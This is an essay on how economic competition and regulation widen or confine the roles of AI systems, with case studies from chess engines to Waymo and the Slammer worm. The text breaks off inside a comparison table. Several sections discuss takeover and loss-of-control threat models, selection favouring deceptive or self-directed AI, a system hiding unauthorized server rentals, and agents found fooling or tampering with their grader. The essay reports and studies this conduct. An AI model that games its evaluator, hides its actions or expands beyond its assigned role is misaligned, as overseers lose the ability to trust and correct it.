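Suppose a company asked a general model to design a new protein. The model could plan the work, write the code and propose candidates, then use AlphaFold to predict their shapes. AlphaFold would still only predict shapes, but as a tool within a larger system that could now do more.

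If a specialist could design proteins too, price would probably have little influence on the company's choice between it and a general model, because laboratory work is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a design costs $100, and that the design itself costs $5 from a general model and 5 cents from a specialist. If 11 per cent of the specialist's designs work, each success costs about $910. If 12 per cent of the general model's designs work, each success costs $875. One extra success per hundred tests outweighs the hundredfold difference in the price of a design. In work like this, specialist and general models have to compete on accuracy.

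### Who ends up in the narrow job

When a specialist is cheaper, the utility gets a pump controller that can't trade electricity or audit accounts. The benefit is that a capable system has one less place from which to expand. But the utility has given the job to a less capable system rather than confining a capable one, and the general model remains available for other work.

At low volumes the general model is cheaper, so the utility gives the narrow job to a capable system. But the lower cost gives neither the utility nor the system a reason to limit the system to that job, and the cost comparison favours giving it more to do. Suppose the utility has ten different jobs of 2 million tasks each. Ten specialists would cost $2 million to build and $20,000 to run, while one general model would do everything for $400,000. Each job is far below the volume at which a specialist would break even,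 although the total of 20 million tasks is well above it. These savings, which economists call economies of scope, also give vendors a motive to sell one system for many purposes.

A high price can keep a capable system out of other work. If a general model costs 2 cents per task, nobody will pay for it to do the many tasks worth only 1 cent, even though it could do them well. Once the price falls below 1 cent, it becomes worth using for those tasks.

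## How competition among developers widens or narrows a system's role

Economies of scope let a utility get several jobs done for less money, and they give a model's developer a reason to sell to more industries. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave an early account of the developer's incentive. Training a large general model costs a great deal up front, by one estimate more than $100 million for GPT-4. Adapting the model to one industry costs much less, and answering a single request costs less still. A developer that has already paid for training can enter a new market whenever the income there covers the cost of adapting, running and selling the model.

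Suppose, with invented figures, that software for scheduling pipe repairs could bring in $30 million a year. A developer that already had a general model would spend $20 million a year adapting, running and selling it for this use, and make a profit of $10 million. A newcomer would have the same yearly costs, but would first have to spend $500 million training a comparable model, which would take 50 years to earn back. The newcomer would do better to rent the developer's model, but it would then depend on a company that could become its rival.

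Running a model still costs a lot. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, about 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. But Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, and it can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value. When it must pay for a server even if nobody uses it, nearly any extra revenue from that server is worth having, so these commitments, like the cost of training, push the company towards new markets.

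### Anthropic enters its customers' markets

In May 2026 Anthropic released ten agents for financial work, such as preparing presentations for a bank's clients, checking customers' identities and closing the books each month. *Agents for financial services* describes each agent as a combination of written instructions, connections to the relevant data, and extra Claude models for sub-tasks such as checking how someone valued a company. The agents run on Anthropic's existing models, so the company could enter ten specialized lines of work without training a separate model for each.

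Other companies build products with tools that Anthropic sells them. Anthropic describes these tools in its prospectus as "the same ones we use to build our own applications" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If a customer finds a profitable use for Claude, Anthropic can usually build something similar.

Anthropic released 13 industry-specific tools between February 2025 and May 2026, including products for lawyers and small businesses, according to a count by the technology news site The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). Anthropic used to warn customers before it launched a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does. In November it added tools for spreadsheets, whiteboards and data dashboards.

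Shares in FactSet, which sells financial data, fell by as much as 8.1 per cent after Anthropic released its finance agents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Microsoft's shares fell about 2 per cent after the November launch, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026). These falls reflect investors' fears about competition, as neither company had yet had time to lose many customers.

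The evidence of damage is better for smaller firms. Zhu Yingli's Chinese-language article *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (2026) describes a product that wrote academic papers for students. In 2023 it brought in about 10 million yuan, roughly half of it profit. By 2025 general chatbots could write long texts very cheaply or for free, and the product's revenue fell to zero. Making their models better at writing was enough to destroy the business, so the chatbots' developers didn't have to target it.

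An application firm also pays its potential rival, the developer, for every use. Suppose the firm charges a customer $20 a month and pays the developer $15 for usage that costs the developer $7, leaving the developer $8. If the developer sold its own version for $17 and spent $1 on support, it would make $9, while the application firm would have only $2 left after paying the developer if it matched that price. Zhu reports that Cursor, a program that helps people write software, had a gross margin of −23 per cent in the quarter to January 2026, so it was spending $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. Cursor had shown that people would pay for AI coding, and Anthropic then released Claude Code.

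Anthropic's expansion comes from people's decisions. Claude does more kinds of work, in more copies, because Anthropic sells it for that work. An individual agent used to close a bank's books may still do only that task.

### What application firms can keep

A general model doesn't come with a bank's transactions or a hospital's treatment records. Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that lacking such data would make it hard for developers to replace the companies they supplied. Amazon can see what other merchants sell on its site, but a language model's developer doesn't automatically have a shoe manufacturer's sales history.

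The finance agents partly support this. They get market data from FactSet, Morningstar and other data owners through controlled connections, and Moody's supplies credit ratings and data on more than 600 million companies through its own application inside Claude. Anthropic needs these firms to make its agents useful, but the firms may still lose some business, since a bank that reads FactSet's data through Claude has less need for FactSet's own software.

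Experience with regulated work protects other firms. FIS, which handles payments for thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent with Anthropic to investigate possible money laundering. A bank that already trusts FIS with its payments may prefer to get the agent from FIS, which knows how the bank has to document a case. PYMNTS reports that application firms are similarly promising their own customers products that fit how an industry works and show what the software did.

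Liability may also discourage a developer from taking over a whole job. Anthropic says people review and approve the finance agents' work before anyone files it or sends it to a client. The bank therefore makes the final decision and probably takes much of the blame if it is a bad one. If Anthropic sold finished audits instead of software that helps with them, it would be liable for more. Vipra and Korinek argue that liability and professional licensing rules should be as strict for AI as for people, which would keep this barrier in place.

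An application firm can also protect itself by not depending on one developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market with a developer, an application firm and a rival developer that arrives later. The application firm learns the first model's behaviour and weaknesses by adapting it, which makes staying cheaper than switching. If this knowledge is very valuable, a merger between the firm and the developer can raise their profits and leave customers better off. If it is less valuable, the merger can do harm by tying the product to one model when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. An independent firm therefore has the most to offer when its experience carries over to other models.

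Some firms survive by narrowing their products. One founder told Zhu that general office agents had become the big companies' market, so start-ups would have to build plug-ins that solve more specific problems. He compared the general agent to a browser and the plug-in to a web page that someone has to open.

These barriers protect a company's place in the market but do little to limit the general model. FIS keeps its banks as customers while using Claude for money-laundering investigations, and it next plans to add agents for credit decisions, fraud prevention and keeping depositors. A small vendor could keep its contract for the city's water because it has twenty years of pressure readings, and still run its system on the same model as everyone else.

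### Limited services or general agents

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI could become extremely capable while each system kept to a limited job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task with limited resources in a limited time. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design. Others would do AI research, including creating new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted.

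In Drexler's picture, developers improve a service by building a better version, with help from other services, and replacing the old one. The service doesn't improve by acquiring resources while it works, so a translation service can get better every year without planning for the future. Drexler accepted that people could build general agents with long-term goals, but he argued that they wouldn't need to, because the services could provide the same benefits.

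In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against an earlier version of this idea, proposals to build AI tools that give advice and leave people to act on it. He expected agents to outcompete these tools because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn better, by choosing which data to examine, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort.

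The delay from human approval can be enough to widen a system's role. If an AI system adjusts the pumps at each of a water utility's 20 stations once a minute, it makes 1,200 decisions an hour. An engineer who takes five minutes to approve each one can handle 12 an hour, so the utility would need 100 engineers on duty. It would soon let the system act without approval, or buy from a vendor whose system did.

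But this is an argument against requiring approval for each action, and not all of Drexler's services require that. A pump controller can act within a second and still only run the pumps. Gwern's argument about learning is a bigger problem for Drexler, since a system that chooses its own data and experiments may benefit from looking outside its task. How much it gains depends on the job. A pump controller might need only a few extra data sources, whereas a system doing scientific research could use almost anything.

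AI products have since moved towards autonomy, as Gwern expected. According to the prospectus that Rijo quotes, Claude Code goes beyond suggesting the next line of code and also plans, writes, tests and debugs. Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, opens files and operates other programs to complete office tasks. In September Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary chat product, so users could go from a question to a long task in one conversation.

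General agents have also absorbed limited products. One founder in Zhu's article raised more than a million dollars in December 2025 for software that split a request into steps and ran them as a workflow. A month later, general agents began to use "skills", packages of instructions that anyone could add. Investors decided that skills would replace workflows, and the founder couldn't raise another round.

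The finance agents look more like Drexler's services. Each has a named task, and when one runs on Anthropic's platform, the customer can set permissions for every tool and inspect a log of every action. Businesses evidently want AI to do limited jobs and leave clear records. A general model is doing these jobs, though, so the limits are instructions and permissions that the customer can change. Drexler was right that limited services would be useful, but the products of 2025 and 2026 give little support to the hope that such services would make general agents unnecessary.

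### Why restraint is hard to keep up alone

Developers might face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off keeping their systems in limited roles but each has an incentive to expand its own system's role. Suppose there are two developers, and each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back. If only one expands, it takes the other's customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both expand, they spend heavily, take more risks and get 2 each. Whatever its rival does, a developer gains 1 by expanding, so both expand and each gets 2 instead of 3.

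Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds similar reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus. By his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will pace the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does the same. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to tell investors it won't fall behind, but one would also expect this position from the prisoner's dilemma.

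Vipra and Korinek warned of such a race in 2023, when companies were already responding to each other. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google began holding back AI papers until it had turned the research into products. Vipra and Korinek point out that a market with fewer developers might be safer in this respect, since a dominant company has less reason to rush and bears more of the damage from an accident. Such a company would also have more power over prices and regulators, and its model would be used in more places.

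The payoffs change if expansion could be a disaster for everyone. Suppose that whenever at least one developer expands, there is a 20 per cent chance that the systems get out of control, an outcome worth −6 to each developer. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

| This developer's choice | Rival holds back, no shared risk | Rival expands, no shared risk | Rival holds back, 20% risk | Rival expands, 20% risk |
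| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Expand | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

With the shared risk, a developer does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 45 per cent likely to do the same. If it thinks the chance is lower, it should expand, even though it would prefer that neither did. In this kind of game, called an assurance game, the developers mainly need a way to check on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty. If a developer that expands has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than 2 to outweigh the gain of 1.

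### A limit held by agreement

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed that governments prevent developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Systems with one or two of these properties would be allowed, within safety rules. These would include a highly intelligent controller that ran only pumps and a highly intelligent general adviser that couldn't act by itself.

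Governments would enforce the limit mainly through computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Aguirre suggests caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, with security features in the chips to help verify them. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Safer, narrower systems would face lighter rules, which would give companies a financial reason to build those instead.

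Aguirre argues that no one would win the race, because the system would end up with the power that a company or country hoped to gain from it. In the table, this is a shift from the columns without shared risk to those with it. Governments that accept his argument should want an agreement they can verify. Those that think the danger is small, or that only a rival's system would be dangerous, still have a reason to cheat.

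A cap on computing power also gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁷ operations allows abilities that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies and be harder to verify.

Autonomy is difficult to limit because even if a developer trains a general adviser within the rules, a user can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. Gwern's argument implies that many users would want to. An agreement to limit autonomy would therefore have to cover both the few companies that train models and the far larger number that deploy them.

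An agreement to keep systems narrow would also give up whatever general agents could have done. Aguirre thinks, much as Drexler does, that narrower systems could provide most of the benefits. The weakness in both views is that customers in 2026 often chose the general agent. But the prices they paid didn't include the risk to everyone else, so their choices don't show that an agreement would be a mistake.

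### Competition can make learners specialize

Competition sometimes narrows a role without any agreement among the competitors. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes with the same food, and one died out. The competitive exclusion principle generalises this result. It holds that two species with identical niches can't stably coexist, so one has to disappear or live differently.

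In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) tested whether learning programs would divide up work in this way. The programs made predictions from real data in six fields, including commodity prices, weather and city traffic. Conditions kept changing, for example between rising and falling markets, and each program chose a prediction method in every round. Only the program with the best result learned from that round. It became more likely to use the same method in those conditions, and its record shifted towards those conditions.

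Li measured specialization with an index that is 0 if a program's record is spread evenly over all the conditions and 1 if it is all in one. The average was 0.75 when programs got a bonus in their favourite conditions. With four possible conditions, a program would score about that if it had 93 per cent of its record in one and the rest spread evenly over the others. Without the bonus, the index still exceeded 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for random behaviour.

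Specialization needed winner-take-all rewards, because with softer competition a program could do reasonably well by hedging across several conditions. It also needed varied conditions, because if one kind of weather occurs nearly all the time, all the programs compete over it.

The experiment is limited evidence about whether a system would stay in a niche. Every program entered every round, even in conditions where it rarely won, so the index shows where programs succeeded but gives no sign that they would turn down other work. The programs also could not use their winnings to buy more computing power or copy themselves. A developer that spreads one training cost over many markets can buy more computing power and run more copies of its system, and might win in all of them.

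### Systems that spread

If limited systems compete with expanding ones, the expanding ones may become more common each year. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection: systems vary, new versions resemble the old ones, and some get copied more than others. He expected companies and armies under competitive pressure to choose systems that act with less supervision, and he thought selfish and deceptive traits would often help a system spread.

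Systems that take on extra work can become more common without wanting to spread. Suppose a tenth of the water systems in use readily take on extra work, and the rest only run the pumps. If the number of expanding systems grows by 50 per cent a year and the number of limited ones by 10 per cent, the expanding type makes up half the total after about seven years. The limited systems also increase in number over that time, and their behaviour doesn't change.

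However, people decide which systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed. If utilities refused to renew any system that had ever rented a server without permission, restraint would help a system spread. Even then, a system that hid its rentals would do better than one that admitted to them. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on buyers rewarding expansion or failing to notice it.

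Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate how reliably people would have to choose helpful AI systems over self-directed ones. In their model, a family of AI systems shares its weights and infrastructure. A helpful system gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed system uses all its resources to make more systems. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability p of a failure that affects the whole family. People then help some systems recover, restoring a helpful one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The family can also recover partly by itself, and k is its capacity to do so divided by the capacity that people provide.

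If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful activity that gives a family the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. Being helpful works like insurance. It costs something in every normal cycle and pays off after a failure. The other terms reduce its value, because people sometimes restore the wrong systems and because a family that can restore itself needs less insurance. The table uses p = 0.02 and c = 0.05.

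| Accuracy of people's choices (s) | AI's own capacity to recover (k) | Share of helpful activity that selection favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 0 | 35% |
| 80% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |

Selection stops favouring helpfulness even when people choose correctly three times out of four. Even if people never make a mistake, it also stops once the systems can do about 41 per cent as much to restore themselves as people can do to restore them.

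Those conditions can weaken. If a fixed amount of human help is spread across a growing number of systems, each gets less. People may also stop choosing carefully, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. A city that audits its water system makes the vendor behave better in forty cities, so each city would prefer that another city pay for the audit.

People may not survive if AI systems are only partly helpful. If helpful activity does people as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and AI's influence keeps growing with its numbers, at least half of the systems' activity has to be helpful, so the 20 per cent in the table would be too little. The human population would then shrink towards zero if the AI population could outgrow it without human help. In the model, however, systems that can't recover at all by themselves can't drive humanity to extinction, because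 they decline along with the people who repair them.

The model leaves out a great deal, and populations can coexist in it without staying in a niche, since both grow without limit when Lo and Zhao's conditions hold. The reasoning applies to niches only if people specifically reward restraint, for instance by restoring after an outage only the water systems with no out-of-scope actions in their logs.

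Lo and Zhao show that very strong penalties for expansion can favour systems that look compliant or escape inspection if people can't judge behaviour accurately. They cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In their model, good behaviour that depends on restrictions also tends to fade once the restrictions end, which is a problem for any agreement that a later government could drop.

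### When limited systems cover everything

An economy could come to depend on AI without any system going beyond its limited role. One system might run the water supply, another payroll and another the ambulances, each with its own access and budget. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence in this way. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI meets those needs, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

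Suppose a city gets $60 million of its $100 million budget from taxes on wages. If automated systems take over half of the paid work, the city loses $30 million and replaces it by taxing the companies that own the systems. Although every system is still doing only the job that somebody gave it, the council now depends on those companies for 30% of its income, and they can threaten to move elsewhere.

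People could respond by voting for different taxes or sharing out ownership of AI companies, and capable AI advisers might help them do it. This objection is serious because nothing in the example takes away anyone's vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, the state and culture affect one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend more on influencing governments, and AI may also produce much of what voters read. Reforms would be easier while people still do enough of the work for a strike to matter.

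Having many separate systems can also give a false impression of safety if they share a model. Vipra and Korinek warn that an economy relying on one model, or a few, could suffer the same failure everywhere at once. A faulty model update could stop the pumps, the payroll and the ambulance dispatch on the same morning, even if none of those systems had access to the others.

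## What has kept specialized automated systems confined

Many automated systems have spent years in limited roles, and some do their jobs far better than any person could. Whether this record shows that a more capable AI would also stay in a limited role depends on what each system could have done elsewhere, what kept it in its role, and who or what changed the role's limits if they changed. These factors vary widely across six well-known cases.

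### From AlphaGo to MuZero

A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move. With more computing power, it examines more positions but still returns a chess move. The engine Stockfish could only play chess, even though it examined almost 900 times as many positions a second as DeepMind's AlphaZero. Stockfish examined about 70 million and AlphaZero about 80,000, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

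DeepMind's methods were much more general than the individual programs it built with them. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied self-play to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three, because the strongest chess and shogi programs had been built around knowledge specific to each game.

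DeepMind gave up a useful shortcut to make AlphaZero's method general. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so a program can learn several positions from one. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and AlphaZero didn't use it even for Go. It still played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to work out where a move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns a model of the game instead. MuZero converts a Go board or a video game screen into an internal summary, predicts how each action would change that summary, and searches those predictions for a good plan. This let it master Atari video games as well as Go, chess and shogi. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a project that applied MuZero to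 video compression.

Within a few years, researchers applied the method first to one board game and eventually to a practical engineering problem, but none of the trained programs transferred from one problem to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't have played Go because its inputs and outputs described only chess.

A chess network easily passes the tests of stability, but only because it can't do anything else.

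### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of chemical units that make it up. By 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million of its results, but each one is still a predicted shape.

People widened AlphaFold's role in two ways. DeepMind trained a new version, released in 2024, that also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Other researchers used the old version to design proteins. They start with a trial sequence, see what shape AlphaFold predicts, adjust the sequence, and repeat until the prediction matches the shape they want.

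AlphaFold still only predicts protein shapes. Such a narrow output strongly limits what a system can do by itself, but it is a weaker limit on what people can do with the system.

### A hurricane model beside human forecasters

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day cyclone forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Forecasters had usually relied on coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed local models to predict its strength. The new model, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms, predicts both. Its role is broader than that of either older kind of model, but it can only produce forecasts.

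The model's operators have greatly increased the computing power it uses. It produced 50 possible futures for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, so that forecasters could see rare cases, such as a storm that strengthens very quickly. Running this many is practical because one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. A thousand take at most about 17 hours of chip time, or ten minutes on a hundred chips. Google DeepMind also released the model's weights, so anyone can now run a copy.

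The US National Hurricane Center still issues the official forecasts and warnings for the Atlantic. Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* describes an early demonstration of the company's AI model to experts there. One expert, who had written years earlier that forecasts of storms' paths might have reached their limits, called the model's performance potentially revolutionary. TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* (2025) reports that early evaluations of the model's first season, in 2025, showed it clearly outperforming the physics-based models that national weather agencies use.

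This better forecasting tool didn't take over the human forecasters' role. Besides a predicted path, a warning requires someone to decide when to alert a coast, explain how uncertain the forecast is, and answer for the decision. The model can't issue a warning and has no stake in whether one is issued.

Its influence can still grow. During the 2025 season, it predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Google DeepMind says this helped the center warn people early. If forecasters always adopted its predictions, those predictions would in effect determine where the warnings went. A rule about who may issue warnings wouldn't prevent this, because the forecasters would still be issuing them.

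### Software that screens for eye disease

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. It checks whether the pictures are good enough and then reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. No eye specialist has to examine the pictures first.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and Lavin describe the system as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine. In the trial, it correctly identified 87.2 per cent of patients who had the disease and 90.7 per cent of those who didn't.

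The authorization is for an intended use, which specifies the patients and the purpose. For IDx-DR, the patients are adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The clinic must also use the Topcon NW400 camera. The software could process a photograph of someone outside that group, but its answer might be much less useful.

Suppose 20 per cent of a clinic's diabetic patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the software would correctly flag about 174 and wrongly flag about 74, so 70 per cent of those flagged would have it. If the clinic instead screened 1,000 members of the general public, of whom 2 per cent have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about 91, so only 16 per cent of those flagged would have it. The second result rests on the generous assumption that the software is equally accurate for both groups.

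The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) created a category broader than IDx-DR's own role, covering software that screens eye images for retinal diseases in general. The maker of IDx-DR could train it to find other diseases, but would have to show the FDA that it worked before selling it for that purpose.

The maker also needs permission for many smaller changes. US rules generally require a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a copy of an FDA record, shows that IDx-DR went through this process for an updated workflow. The company had to show that untrained operators could still take good pictures. Innolitics lists another IDx-DR submission that took 269 days. In both cases the disease, the patients and the camera stayed the same.

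Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve planned changes to a device in advance. A maker might specify how it will retrain the software and what accuracy each new version must reach, then release new versions under that plan without seeking approval each time. These plans make a system easier to improve, but they generally can't expand its role because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

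The legal limits on IDx-DR's use restrict the manufacturer more than the clinic. US doctors may generally use an authorized device for another purpose if they judge it right for a patient, so a doctor could use IDx-DR on someone outside the approved group. The system would still report only on diabetic retinopathy. Since its design alone would have confined it almost as much, it is hard to say how much of its confinement comes from the law.

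### Waymo's growing territory

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Each car has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day within the approved parts of California. The domain includes rain and fog but excludes driverless trips when snow or ice is widespread on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its domain, it should bring itself to a safe stop.

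eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* explains that this makes the cars Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 5 car could drive in all the conditions that a human can.

Of the six systems, Waymo's comes closest to being able to work outside its niche. A street just beyond the boundary may look much like one just inside it, and Waymo says its technology is "highly transferable to new environments". But the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside the approved domain, so Waymo has to build that limit into its cars.

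To widen the domain, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must drive at least 25,000 test miles in it and submit an updated safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicles are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including changing the days of operation.

Regulators can also change the limits for everyone. In April 2026, California adopted rules that opened its roads to large driverless vehicles for freight and public transport, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

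A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) recounts how Waymo's territory grew:

| DMV approval | CPUC approval | Area added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By December 2022 | August 2023 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County |
| January 2024 | March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
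| March 2025 | May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José |
| November 2025 | August 2026 | Further parts of Northern and Southern California |

In the last step, Waymo's permit area grew to cover the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California as far as the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

San Diego's public transport agency protested, fearing that stalled cars would block buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would hurt taxi drivers and that cities should have a say in whether driverless taxis came to their streets. CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the other objections were policy matters for the commission's separate rulemaking. Their job was to check whether Waymo's plan for protecting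 passengers met the existing rules, and they found that it did.

That division of work is reasonable, since a company needs to know which rules it has to meet. But staff who check one step at a time don't have to decide whether the steps together go too far. In under four years, Waymo's permitted area grew from one city and part of a neighbouring county to much of the state, without any of its cars having to drive outside the area allowed at the time.

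The area where people can hail a ride has also grown quickly. In August 2024 it covered 79 square miles of Los Angeles County, according to *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders* (Waymo, 2024). In May 2026 Waymo said it would cover more than 1,400 square miles across 11 cities within weeks. By 2 September the service operated in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

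On 27 October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in five cities. That brings its total to about 1,650 square miles, assuming it kept all its earlier territory and not counting the cities it opened in between. San Diego's service area grew by 80 per cent, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). The company is also preparing to operate in Madrid and Toronto.

A driverless taxi service doesn't immediately expand to every area where regulators allow it. Waymo tests each new area before sending driverless cars there, and it needs vehicles, depots and customers to make the area worthwhile. In October 2026 its Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles, compared with the 315 that Waymo's *Where you can go* gives for Phoenix. Hutchinson's distinction between fundamental and realised niches fits quite well here, with a legal boundary somewhere between the two.

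Waymo's good performance within its permitted limits became a reason to expand them. The company calculates that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. Its latest California application had 29 supporters, including groups representing blind people, cyclists and victims of drunk driving, and many of the supporters mentioned safety. Permission should expand this way if the evidence is sound, but as a result a system may move beyond its original role sooner if it performs well.

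### A worm that ran out of computers

The Slammer worm was a small program that copied itself between computers over the internet. Nobody had given it a limited role. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it appeared on 25 January 2003 and at first doubled in number every 8.5 seconds. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines in total, and that the disruption led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

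At its initial rate, the Slammer worm would have grown from one copy to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes and to 10 million about a minute later. It never got near 10 million because it could infect only machines with one particular flaw. Its own traffic also slowed its growth by clogging the networks it used.

Population ecologists describe growth in a limited space with the logistic equation:

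dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here *N* is the current population, *r* is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and *K* is the largest population the surroundings can support. For a worm, *K* is the number of vulnerable machines. Each copy finds new machines to infect at half the original rate when half are infected, and at a tenth of it when 90 per cent are. Moore and colleagues found that Slammer's early spread followed this pattern until congestion slowed it further.

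People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which relieved the networks. But the worm had already infected nearly all the machines it could, so the blocking did nothing to limit its spread. Microsoft had helped limit it months earlier by releasing a patch for the flaw, because each owner who installed the patch reduced *K* by one.

An earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected, about 260 times as long as Slammer. It still infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times Slammer's known total. A faster worm left people less time to react, but the number of vulnerable machines determined how far it could spread.

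Slammer would therefore fail a stability test in which outside resources became easier to get. With ten times as many vulnerable machines, it would probably have infected about ten times as many. If a more capable attacker could find new flaws, it could raise *K*, the limit that stopped Slammer, without people leaving more machines exposed.

### The six cases compared

| System | What it could do outside its niche | What held it in place | Who or what moved the boundary |
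| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engines and AlphaZero | Nothing beyond the game each network learned | Inputs, outputs and training | Researchers trained new programs for other tasks |
| AlphaFold | Nothing by itself, but people could use its predictions for design | Inputs, outputs and training | DeepMind trained a broader version, and researchers found new uses |
| Hurricane model | Nothing beyond forecasting, though its forecasts influence warnings | Its design, and the agencies' responsibility for warnings | Developers ran more forecasts and released the weights |
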